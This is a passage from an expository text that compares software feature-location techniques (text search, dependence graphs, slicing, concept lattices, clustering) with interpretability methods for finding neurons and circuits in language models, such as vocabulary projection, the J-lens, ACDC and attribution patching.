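GPT-4o is also very weak by today's standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well current agents find code. The comparison between kinds of text will probably hold for longer. When the experimenters replaced the RepoLens hints with ordinary one-paragraph summaries of whole functions, mini-SWE-agent's first guess was right only 13.0% of the time, worse than with no hints. AgentLess still gained from the summaries, reaching 19.9%. A summary that blends several jobs can evidently mislead an agent that does reasonably well without it, and summaries of neurons could easily have the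 same effect.

### Reading words from the output weights

One way to get text for a neuron is to ask which words it makes more likely. Mor Geva and colleagues developed the basic technique, which interpretability researchers call vocabulary projection. A transformer's last matrix, $W_U$, turns the residual stream into a score for every token. Applying the same matrix to a neuron's output weights gives the amount that the neuron would add to each token's score, per unit of activation, if its output reached the end of the network unchanged:

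$$s=W_U\,w_{out}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and their rows in $W_U$ are the directions from the superposition example: (1, 0) for "coffee", (−0.5, 0.87) for "Paris" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "Python". A neuron with output weights (−0.4, 0.9) has a dot product of −0.40 with the row for "coffee", 0.98 with "Paris" and −0.58 with "Python". It promotes "Paris" when its activation is positive and mainly "Python" when its activation is negative, because the signs flip.

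Doing this for every neuron produces a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, which in feature location is called a term-by-unit matrix. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 36,864 neurons, so its table has about 1.9 billion entries, all computed from the weights without running the model on any text. A searcher looking for neurons that promote "Paris" sorts the row for that token. The idea behind idf applies here too, because a word that thousands of neurons promote does little to identify any one of them.

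Attention heads can be matched with text in a similar way. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes MAPS, a method by Elhelo and Geva that projects a head's weight matrices into the vocabulary on both the input and the output side. The result is a table of which input tokens lead the head to promote which output tokens. A head that turns countries into their capitals should have high entries for pairs such as "France" and "Paris" or "Italy" and "Rome". MAPS scores heads on such relations, so it is about the closest thing there is to a ready-made search for the capital of France. However, the searcher has to write the relation down as pairs of tokens.

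### The J-lens

Vocabulary projection is weak because it assumes that a neuron's output reaches the end of the network unchanged. A neuron in an early layer may write something that looks meaningless when projected through $W_U$ but that a later layer turns into "Paris". Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Transformer Circuits Thread, July 2026) introduced the J-lens, which takes the layers in between into account.

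It does so with a Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each number at one layer on each number at another. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses for eight models, defines the J-lens as this matrix averaged over many inputs. Leaving out some rescaling, the readout for a neuron in layer $\ell$ is

$$s=W_U\,J_\ell\,w_{out}\qquad\qquad J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{target}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

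where $h$ is the residual stream. If the layers in between did nothing, $J_\ell$ would be the identity matrix and the J-lens would give the same words as plain projection.

Averaging over contexts can hide a neuron's effect. If a neuron's output raises the score of "Paris" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero. The readout is also a list of single tokens, so a concept with no one-word name is hard to look up.

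An experiment in a blog post, *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026), gives some idea of how much that second limit matters. Makwana ran the lens backwards on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to turn a few words for a behaviour into a vector that should produce it. The vectors worked very well for simple behaviours, such as answering in capital letters, but were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words can't express. Word queries to a network probably also work well only for what a few words can express.

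### Descriptions written from examples

The other source of text is the network's input. The usual method is to run a large amount of text through the network, collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and prompt a language model to describe what they have in common. The description might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". In 2023, Bills and colleagues did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions.

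A second language model tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the neurons, or a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more. The descriptions were often too broad, but a low score can also occur because the predicting model used a good description badly.

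Newer descriptions are much better. Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions by experimenting on each neuron. These were precise enough for a model to compose new text from them that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses the blending problem that hurt the function summaries in Expensify. One agent writes broad guesses about a neuron, another breaks them into single ideas, a third groups those into distinct meanings, and a fourth repeatedly revises each meaning against the neuron's actual activations. A neuron with two roles then gets two entries, and a query can match either.

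Once the descriptions exist, searching them is ordinary information retrieval. Neuronpedia offers a public search over 50 million SAE latents and other vectors, ranked by how close in meaning their explanations are to the query. This is the most direct counterpart of ranking a program's methods by their words. The vocabulary problem is milder here because a search by meaning can match "seat of government" to "capital". But no similarity measure can match a query to an explanation that leaves out the searcher's concept entirely.

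*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation vector into a passage of English and another copy turns the passage back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed vector is close to the original. Each passage describes the model's state at one token of one text, so it can't serve as a name for a neuron. The passages could still help a searcher find the tokens at which a model is processing the capital of France, and so decide where to record a trace.

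### A description that never mentions John

A text search of the automatic descriptions for "John" would miss the Llama neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel. The neuron's description leaves out the name, even though it is the one thing the two uses have in common.

The same neuron could mislead a searcher in a second way. According to Shone and Dunlap, it acts through negative activations, so it adds $-w_{out}$ to the residual stream. A searcher who projected $w_{out}$ and read only the highest-scoring words would miss "John" again, because it would be among the lowest-scoring. Reading both ends of the list would reveal it with no extra computation.

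A neuron's description and its output differ because they depend on different weights. The input weights determine which texts activate the neuron, and the output weights determine what it then adds. Training adjusts both to improve the model's predictions, and nothing requires them to relate to the same subject.

The mismatch can also produce false matches. A neuron that activates on text about Paris might add a vector that promotes French surnames. A search of descriptions for "Paris" would rank it highly, but switching it off might not change the model's answer about the capital. Feldhus and Kopf's survey distinguishes two kinds of test. Input-based tests, which the Paris neuron would pass, check whether text that fits the description activates the unit. Output-based tests, which it would fail, change the unit's activation and check whether the model's output changes in line with the description.

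Method names can be misleading too. A method called `checkFile` may have started to delete files years after someone named it. But a method's name is normally meant to state what the method does, while a description written from activating examples is more like a name based on the method's callers. Under that convention, Freemind's `saveInternal` would be called something like `afterTimerOrSaveCommand`. The name would be accurate, but a programmer looking for the code that saves the map would overlook it.

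The remedy is similar in both cases: the programmer reads the method's body, and the searcher reads the neuron's output words. The method's body is more informative because it shows what the method does under every condition, while the output words show only the neuron's effect on the next word. Neurons that work mainly by influencing other neurons may have output words that make no sense.

### Choosing neurons by their text

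Shone and Dunlap tested whether text about a neuron's inputs and outputs is enough to pick useful neurons. For each neuron in several open models, they used the passages that activate it most, an automatic description, and the words that the J-lens decodes from its output. Given a concept, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on this text. Neither method needed labelled examples of the concept or any further training.

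They first used the chosen neurons as detectors, taking a neuron's activation on a passage as a sign that the concept was present. The neurons beat a keyword search on harmful text and generally beat a similarity search on the text itself, though trained classifiers usually did better. This is a respectable result for a method that uses no labels. For someone who only wants a detector and already has a few hundred labelled examples, training a classifier is the better choice.

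The second test was steering, which means shifting a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream while it runs. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons' own output vectors steered about as well as vectors from trained methods. So compared with trained methods, the text search did better at steering than at detection. That fits the John neuron, whose output is simpler than the range of inputs that activate it.

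Detection is evidence that the neurons represent the concept, and steering is evidence that their output vectors can make the model express it. Neither shows that these neurons are where the model normally produces the concept. Adding a large multiple of the John neuron's vector will probably make the model output "John" even in contexts where the neuron plays no part. Testing whether the model depends on the neuron in ordinary text requires ablating it there.

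For a single fact, the query also has to cover more than the answer. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, and that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a search for "Paris" alone would return only some of them. Programmers searching code handle the same problem by trying several queries. A searcher could likewise look for neurons whose text mentions France, capital cities or French landmarks, and test them all together.

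## Following dependencies from a known starting point

A text search usually finds a few of the right units and misses the rest. In code, the usual next step is to look at what those units call and what calls them. This search is static, meaning it doesn't run the program, so it can find code that no test reaches.

### Searching a dependence graph

A dependence graph has a node for each method or global variable, and an edge wherever one method calls another or uses a variable. The programmer picks a starting node, called the seed, and looks at its neighbours. Dit and colleagues describe a procedure by Chen and Rajlich in which the programmer inspects one node at a time and marks it relevant or irrelevant, and a tool uses those marks to propose the next nodes. In a trial on the Mosaic web browser, a programmer locating a concept for a maintenance task inspected 22 of the program's 984 functions.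 The number was low partly because the programmer decided at every step which edges not to follow.

Following every edge would give a much longer list. Suppose a text search of Freemind has found method 4, which sets up the autosave job. In the call graph that Rubin and Chechik use, the first step from there adds method 2, which method 4 calls, and methods 7 and 8, which call method 4. The second step adds method 3, which method 7 calls, and the 24 unrelated methods that method 8 calls. Method 1 appears only at the third step, as a caller of method 3. By then the search has collected at least 31 methods, of which four are correct. It reaches method 1 only through the manual save, because the call graph doesn't show the direct link from method 4, which goes through the timer's queue.

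### Specificity and reinforcement

Robillard (2008), in *Topology Analysis of Software Dependencies*, proposes ranking the neighbours so that the programmer can start with the most promising ones. A neighbour is specific if it has few connections, and it is reinforced if its connections lead to units the programmer has already marked as interesting. To score a method $s$ that calls a seed $x$, the formula is

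$$\text{degree}=\left(\frac{1+|F\cap I|}{|F|}\cdot\frac{|B\cap I|}{|B|}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $I$ is the set of seeds, $F$ contains the methods that call $x$, and $B$ contains the methods that $s$ calls. For a method that a seed calls, the call directions in $F$ and $B$ are reversed. The exponent only spreads out the scores.

Take methods 3 and 4 as seeds. Methods 1 and 7 both call method 3, and neither is a seed, so the first fraction is 1/2 for each. Method 1 calls only method 3, which makes its second fraction 1/1, and its score is $0.5^{1/4}\approx0.84$. Method 7 calls methods 3 and 4, which are both seeds, so its second fraction is 2/2 and it also scores 0.84. The other neighbours work out as follows, using only the calls that Rubin and Chechik describe:

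| Method | Part of autosave? | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 5 | No | 1.00 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.84 |
| 7 | No | 0.84 |
| 8 | No | 0.37 |

Rubin and Chechik explain the two ideas without the formula and expect method 1 to score higher than method 7, since one of method 7's three connections is with method 8. But the formula handles each direction of a call separately, so the calculation doesn't include the call from 8 to 7. Method 5 scores highly because method 3 is its only caller in this small graph. Any other callers in the full program would lower its score.

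Robillard's own test was larger. It started from the four methods and fields in the text editor jEdit that have "autosave" in their names. They have 31 neighbours, six of which Robillard judged to be clearly relevant. Five of those six ranked in the top nine, and the method that triggers autosaving ranked first. A general method for reading settings, used in 55 places in the program, ranked last. Robillard acknowledges that judging relevance himself could have biased the result.

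### Why slices are so large

Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced in 1981, follows values instead of whole methods. A slice contains every statement that may affect a chosen variable at a chosen point in the program. In Freemind's method 4, for example, a slice for the autosave interval includes the line that reads `time_for_automatic_save` and leaves out the line that reads the number of temporary files. But it must also include the general routine for reading settings and any code that can change what that routine returns.

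Slices grow quickly this way. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) computed every slice of 43 programs with up to 136,000 lines of code. Even with the most precise method, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. In Freemind, a third of the methods would be about 1,800.

The main reason, according to Robillard, is that a statement often depends on many others through a chain of intermediate ones. A static search must also allow for every possible input, so it includes code that doesn't matter on the runs the programmer cares about. One way to limit the search, described by Rubin and Chechik, is for the programmer to name "barrier" methods that it may not pass through. Another is dynamic slicing, which includes only the statements that affected the value on a particular run.

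### Slicing a neural network

A static slice of a network would be nearly useless, since almost every neuron can affect every output. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore adapted dynamic slicing to networks in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their tool, NNSlicer, takes a set of inputs and a set of output neurons, such as pictures of cats and the "cat" output, and returns the neurons and connections that contribute most to those outputs on those inputs.

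NNSlicer first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's average activation. It then runs the chosen inputs and calculates how far each neuron departs from its average. Finally, it works backwards from the output. If a neuron has contribution $C$ and has departed from its average by $\Delta y$, then an earlier neuron that feeds into it through a connection of weight $w_i$ gets

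$$c_i=C\cdot\Delta y\cdot w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

where $\Delta x_i$ is the earlier neuron's own departure from its average.

Suppose the "cat" neuron has $C=1$ and three neurons feed into it, with $w_i\Delta x_i$ equal to 3, −1 and 0.1. Together they change it by $\Delta y=2.1$, so their contributions are 6.3, −2.1 and 0.21. NNSlicer drops the smallest contributions as long as their combined influence on the neuron stays below a threshold, so it might drop the third here. It then records only the signs of the others, +1 and −1, and repeats the step for the neurons that feed into them. A neuron's total grows large when it contributes in the same direction along many routes and on many inputs.

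Zhang and colleagues tested the slices in three applications, using small image classifiers. The application closest to feature location was pruning. They chose some of the ten classes in a standard photo collection, computed a slice for those classes and removed the connections that contributed least. The network still classified the chosen classes with about 80% accuracy after losing 55% of its weights, without retraining. It did much worse on the other classes, so the slice was partly specific to the chosen ones. But the slice contained 45% of the weights, a larger share than the average static slice of a program.

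In another test, an attacker had up to 50,000 images to retrain a network with half of its weights hidden. Accuracy on the protected classes stayed below 10% when NNSlicer chose the hidden weights, but was above 30% with the other selection methods, including random selection.

A classifier also used slices to detect images that someone had altered to fool the network. It learned which slices normally go with each class and raised an alarm when an image's slice didn't fit the network's answer. Across 17 kinds of attack, it caught every altered image, and 83% of its alarms were correct. The best alternative also caught them all, but only 67% of its alarms were correct. This shows that slices reflect how the network reached its answer, but it doesn't show that any one neuron in them matters.

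NNSlicer handled only convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, and took about nine minutes to slice one input on the largest network tested. Zhang and colleagues started only from output neurons, although they suggest that a slice for an intermediate neuron could be useful. That would be closer to what a programmer does with a seed.

### Measuring connections in a language model

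Researchers who study language models call this kind of search "circuit discovery". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) relate it to 1990s work that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks. Circuit discovery also closely resembles a search through a dependence graph, except that the searcher has to measure each edge.

The basic measurement is activation patching. The searcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", replaces one activation with its value from "The capital of Italy is", and records how much the output changes. Causal tracing does the reverse, restoring original values in a corrupted run. The searcher can also patch a single connection, so that one later unit receives the new value and the others receive the original. This separates a unit's direct effect on the output from its effect through other units.

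Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and goes through the connections that lead into it. It replaces each connection's value with the value from the control input and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ from those of the full model. If patching a connection increases this difference by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the connection permanently. It then does the same for each earlier unit until it reaches the input.

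One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It also recovered all five component types in their circuit.

That comparison is reassuring, but the earlier circuit isn't a dependable gold set. Conmy and colleagues point out that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary connections and leave out important ones.

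### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC is slow because each measurement takes another run of the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates all the effects together using gradients. If a unit has activation $a$ on the original input and $a'$ on the control, then patching it changes the measured output $m$ by approximately

$$\Delta m\approx(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

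The searcher needs one run on each input and one backward pass to get the slopes.

The estimate is poor when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose the score of "Paris" rises as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. If the activation is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the control, the slope at 3 is zero, so the neuron seems not to matter, but replacing its activation with the control's would lower the score.

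Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used to score knowledge neurons, reduces this error but needs more backward passes. A newer method, RelP, needs only one. It holds certain nonlinear factors fixed at their values for the current input, which makes the remaining calculation linear. RelP builds on the relevance propagation that Hashemifar and his co-authors used to look for faulty neurons. Gradient estimates can also do better than direct measurement, as they did on the planted circuit in the MIB benchmark.

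### Tracing circuits through neurons

Most early circuit searches treated attention heads and whole MLP blocks as their smallest units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues traced circuits through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for each of four sentence patterns, and tested them on 40 new pairs.

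They measured faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is MIB's measure $f$, except that everything outside the circuit takes its average activation instead of its value on a control input. Completeness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when the circuit takes average activations and everything else works normally. Its best value is zero, despite the name. Completeness matters because a circuit can be faithful while another part of the network does the same job, a possibility that the Mamba-2 result raised.

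Circuits of about 200 neurons matched SAE latents on this task only when Arora and colleagues used RelP to estimate which neurons mattered. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger, so at least part of the apparent advantage of SAE latents came from a poor estimate.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which had up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence. Even the best method needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. That is an average of at least 100 per neuron, far more than a programmer would want to check by hand.

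Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They then picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that earlier researchers found by using transcoders on a different model.

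Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer as the group's name would suggest. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that those neurons take part in the answer. But the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and their neat division into steps partly reflects how the researchers chose them.

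### What counts as a connection

In Freemind, the eight methods could call one another in 56 ways, but only eight of those calls exist. Anyone can check them by reading the code, and they stay the same whatever the user does.

Weights do contain something similar. Leaving out some rescaling, a neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $w_{out}$ directly changes the input of a later neuron by

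$$a\,(w_{in}\cdot w_{out})$$

where $w_{in}$ is the later neuron's input weights. The dot product depends only on the weights, so a searcher could compute it without running the model. But it is almost never exactly zero. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers, and almost all of them are connected in this sense.

A large dot product also doesn't show that a connection matters, because the first neuron may never activate on text about the concept. And the dot product leaves out influence that passes through attention or other neurons. A useful graph of a network therefore depends on measurements from particular inputs, as a dynamic slice does.

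Specificity and reinforcement would need the same change. Every neuron can influence every neuron in later layers, so counting connections can't show which ones are specific. But if 60% of one neuron's measured influence went to neurons already known to promote "Paris", compared with 5% of another's, the first would be the better candidate, for much the same reason that Robillard's formula favours a method that calls only seeds.

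Measuring effects by patching has the clear advantage of detecting them whatever route they take, so it wouldn't miss an indirect link like the one from method 4 to method 1 in Freemind.

### How the threshold and inputs change the answer

Suppose that removing four connections, one at a time, would increase the difference from the full model by 0.30, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.004. ACDC keeps one connection with a threshold of 0.1 and three with a threshold of 0.01. The result depends on the threshold, so neither set is the true circuit in the way that the eight calls are the true call graph.

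ACDC misses some components at almost any threshold. In the Mary-and-John task, certain attention heads lower the right answer's score. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads when it used the gap between the two names' scores, and otherwise found them only at very small thresholds. Removing a unit that works against the answer doesn't hurt performance, so the unit seems unnecessary. But if code cancels an automatic save when the map hasn't changed, a programmer would probably still count it as part of autosave.

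ACDC's results also depend on the values it uses to replace activations. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two tiny transformers whose weights they had compiled from a known algorithm. It did badly when it replaced activations with their values on control inputs, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at every threshold when it used zeros. Zeros aren't always better, though, because they can push a model into states that no real input would produce.

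The choice of control also affects which steps of the calculation appear in the circuit. Arora and colleagues compared the Dallas question with zero activations, so their circuit includes neurons for both Texas and naming a capital. If they had used the same question about Oakland as the control, the "say a capital" neurons should have been about equally active on both questions and mostly dropped out. That control would suit a search for where the model stores facts about Texas, but not a search for how it names capitals.

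The order of the tests can change which connections ACDC keeps, as Conmy and colleagues found in one case. If two connections back each other up, removing either one might worsen the model's score by only 0.01, while removing both worsens it by 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. A method that tests each one separately in the full model would discard both. In software, a call graph would show both calls. To look for such pairs, a searcher can run ACDC again in the reverse order and check which connections replace those in the first result.

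## Grouping units into modules

Following connections from a seed finds the units around one starting point. Another approach is to sort all the units at once, so that each function's code ends up in its own group. This takes more preparation but also shows which functions share code.

### Sorting code with a lattice

Software reconnaissance compares traces for one function at a time. Eisenbarth, Koschke and Simon, in *Aiding Program Comprehension by Static and Dynamic Feature Analysis*, instead put several related functions into one table and sorted it with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that deals with tables of yes-or-no entries. The table has a row for each unit and a column for each scenario, which is a series of user actions with a visible result. This small example uses three Freemind methods and an invented method that warns the user about a full disk:

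| Unit | Automatic save | Automatic save to a full disk | Manual save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | Runs | Runs | |
| Method 3 | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Method 7 | | | Runs |
| Warning method | | Runs | |

A "formal concept" is a set of units $U$ and a set of scenarios $S$ that determine each other:

$$S=\{s:\text{every unit in }U\text{ runs in }s\}\qquad U=\{u:u\text{ runs in every scenario in }S\}$$

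Despite the name, such a pair needn't match any human concept, so "group" is a safer word for it. To find one, start with any set of scenarios, collect the units that run in all of them, and add any other scenarios that those units share. Starting from the ordinary automatic save gives methods 1 and 3. Both also run when the disk is full, so that scenario joins the group. Repeating this for every set of scenarios gives five groups:

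| Group | Units | Scenarios in which they all run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 7, warning | None |
| B | 1, 3, warning | Automatic save to a full disk |
| C | 3, 7 | Manual save |
| D | 1, 3 | Both automatic saves |
| E | 3 | All three |

The lattice is a diagram of these groups, with smaller groups below the larger ones that contain them. Group E is at the bottom, below C and D. Group D is below B, and A is at the top. Each unit is placed at the lowest group that contains it, so method 3 is at E and method 1 is at D. Units near the bottom are used in many scenarios and are probably general utilities.

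Rubin and Chechik list five classes that a later version of the technique reads off the lattice. For autosave, they are:

| Class | When the unit runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | In all autosave scenarios and no others | Method 1 |
| Relevant | In all autosave scenarios, and possibly others | Method 3 |
| Conditionally specific | In some autosave scenarios and no others | Warning method |
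| Conditionally relevant | In some autosave scenarios, and possibly others | Warning method, if a manual save to a full disk also ran it |
| Irrelevant | Only in scenarios without autosave | Method 7 |

A scenario can use several functions at once. In a drawing program, for example, a user has to draw something before moving it. The units shared by "draw a circle and move it" and "draw a rectangle and move it" include the code for moving, even though neither scenario tests moving alone. Comparing scenarios in this way would be useful for networks too, because almost any sentence involves many concepts.

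Eisenbarth and his co-authors tried the technique on two web browsers. One of them, Mosaic, had 701 routines, of which 359 ran in the bookmark scenarios. They narrowed these to 74 by following calls from the routines high in the lattice, then kept 16 after reading the code. They made the final choice by hand because they knew of no reliable way to separate code specific to a function from general-purpose code. The technique also works only for functions that a user can trigger from outside, so it can't locate internal ones such as garbage collection.

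The history of visited pages was more modular in the Mosaic browser than in Chimera. Mosaic kept it in a separate component with six relevant routines. Chimera built it into the core of the browser, and the 24 relevant routines didn't form an easily removable component. Similarly, a concept that is compact in one language model may be scattered in another.

### Grouping code by its words

The columns of the table can also be words. Rubin and Chechik build a lattice from the words in the names of Freemind's eight methods, which gives 11 groups. Methods 1 and 2 form a group because they share the words "automatic" and "do". The smallest group that contains all four autosave methods also contains method 7, the manual save, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.8. But the words shared by the whole group are "map", "mind" and "model", so nobody looking for autosave would choose it by its label.

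Starting from a query avoids this problem. In *Concept Location using Formal Concept Analysis and Information Retrieval*, Poshyvanyk, Gethers and Marcus use LSI to rank methods against the query, then group the best results by their most characteristic words. A programmer can then browse a few labelled groups instead of one long list. *Feature-to-Code Traceability in a Collection of Software* first clusters similar classes into "code-topics", then matches each cluster to a description of a function.

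Robillard and others grouped methods that developers had changed together. In their study of almost 12 years of changes to seven programs, such groups could have helped with fewer than 12% of the changes, according to Rubin and Chechik.

### Lattices over neurons

To build the same kind of table for a network, the searcher replaces scenarios with inputs and decides when a neuron counts as active. In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) did this for the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They gave each neuron two columns, one for activations above zero and one for the rest. They also made a row for each class from the weights connecting the neurons to that class's output.

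To measure how much information the thresholds discard, they assigned each image to the class with the most similar row and counted how often this matched the network's own answer. They did this with the actual numbers and again with the yes-or-no entries:

| Network | Nonlinear function | Match with actual numbers | Match with yes-or-no entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 94.5% | 55.2% |
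| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 94.4% | 75.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 98.5% | 95.7% |

ReLU never gives a negative number, so a threshold at zero doesn't separate weak activations from strong ones. Hirth and Hanika recommend tanh, whose values fall on both sides of zero. When they trained classifiers with tanh on pictures of fruit and vegetables, the yes-or-no table matched the network's answers about 94–98% of the time, depending on the size of the layer. Someone searching a finished network can't use this advice, because the activation function is chosen when the network is designed.

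The lattices were also very large. A last layer with 16 neurons gave between 126,000 and 134,000 groups, and one with 32 neurons gave between 3.5 and 3.8 million. A searcher can still examine part of a lattice. In one of the fruit networks, for instance, a type of cherry and the plum had identical rows, so no group could separate them. But a lattice of all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small would be far too large to build, so the searcher would first have to shorten the list of neurons by another method.

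*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used SAE latents as the columns. Zero is a more natural threshold for these because an SAE sets most of them to zero on any given input. Requiring several latents to be active together can pick out a concept better than any single latent. For photographs of the tench, a fish, the best single latent in one SAE had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.446, while five latents together scored 0.768.

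The groups matched human concepts much less closely in a language model. The study used 36 SAEs for Gemma-2 2B to look for the concept "begins with this letter". For each letter, it took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these latents approximately matched the letter. The latent for "b" was also active on `getBean` and `listBox`, so it was closer to "has a b near the start".

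The relations between groups were unreliable too. Every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s", so the group for "st" should be inside the group for "s". Of the 58,104 such pairs checked, 0.8% had the expected nesting. In a separate test on artificial data whose labels had no hierarchy, the lattice still contained one because of how the clusters of points lay relative to one another. A lattice alone therefore doesn't show that a model treats one concept as a kind of another.

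Lattices of latents may be better for discovery. When the next larger group above a latent was narrow (less than 1% of tokens), it was a broader category in 70% of cases, such as news media for Reuters and CNN. But 87% of latents had a wide group above them, so this works only for a minority of latents.

### Clustering neurons by their weights

A lattice needs traces. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights alone. They treated a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divided the neurons into 12 clusters, aiming for strong connections inside each cluster and weak ones between clusters. The measure of success is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

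$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $i$, and $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of each member neuron's total connection strength. Take four neurons in a chain, a–b–c–d, with connection strengths 3, 1 and 3. Grouping a with b and c with d cuts only the weak connection, and the n-cut is $1/7+1/7\approx0.29$. Grouping a with c and b with d cuts every connection, and the n-cut is $7/7+7/7=2$, the worst possible value for two clusters.

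A few large weights can make any network look clustered, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. Small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were often more clusterable than all 50 shuffled copies. Many networks trained with pruning, which removes the smallest weights, were too. Large image classifiers built by other researchers were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

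This pattern doesn't hold for every network. A medium-sized classifier of colour photographs trained without pruning was no more clusterable than one with random weights. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. All ten pruned networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clusterable than every copy, but only one of the ten trained on colour photographs was. The paper describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

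One experiment suggests that the clusters partly reflect separate computations. Filan and colleagues trained networks to take two digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum. In this task, different neurons can process each digit before the network combines them. Relative to shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of the same digit.

None of this identifies what a cluster does, so a searcher would still have to compare traces or ablate each cluster to find the one for Paris.

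### Cutting a trained classifier into modules

If the network sorts inputs into classes, a searcher can define the modules in advance. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, treated each class as a concern, the software term for a function that ideally has its own code. They divided 16 small classifiers of digits, letters, clothes and Japanese characters into ten modules each. Each module detects only whether an image belongs to its class. To classify an image, they run all ten modules and, unless exactly one outputs yes, choose the class whose module has the highest confidence.

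The modules together did about as well as the original networks on average, losing 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, but the changes ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 3.5. The modules also overlapped heavily. Pan and Rajan measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is 0 for modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones, and found values from 0.40 to 0.75.

They could reduce the overlap, but the modules then stopped working, because a module needs the shared parts to reject images of other classes. One variant brought the index below 0.15 in 14 of the 16 networks, but none of those 14 was more than 24% accurate. In the other two networks, accuracy was 96% and 84%, and the overlap was again about one half.

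Even the overlapping modules performed poorly on similar classes. When Pan and Rajan combined the modules for T-shirts and shirts, the pair was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A network trained only to separate those two classes was right 85% of the time. The combined modules for trousers and shirts, which are easier to tell apart, scored 99%.

*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* extended the approach to convolutional networks, and another paper extended it to recurrent ones. But Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, report that splitting a network into modules after training still leaves significant overlap between them, which they attribute to the dense connections between layers. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), an overview from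 Rajan's laboratory, likewise describes a trained network as "one dense block of weights".

### Why code can be moved and weights must be retrained

Programmers can use aspect-oriented programming to gather scattered code after they have written a program. They move the code for a concern into a separate unit, called an aspect, with a rule for where it applies. In Gall's fraction example, a single aspect could record entry to and exit from every method. The programmer would delete the tracing calls from the methods, and a tool would insert the aspect's code where the rule applies. The program would behave as before, but all the tracing code would be in one place.

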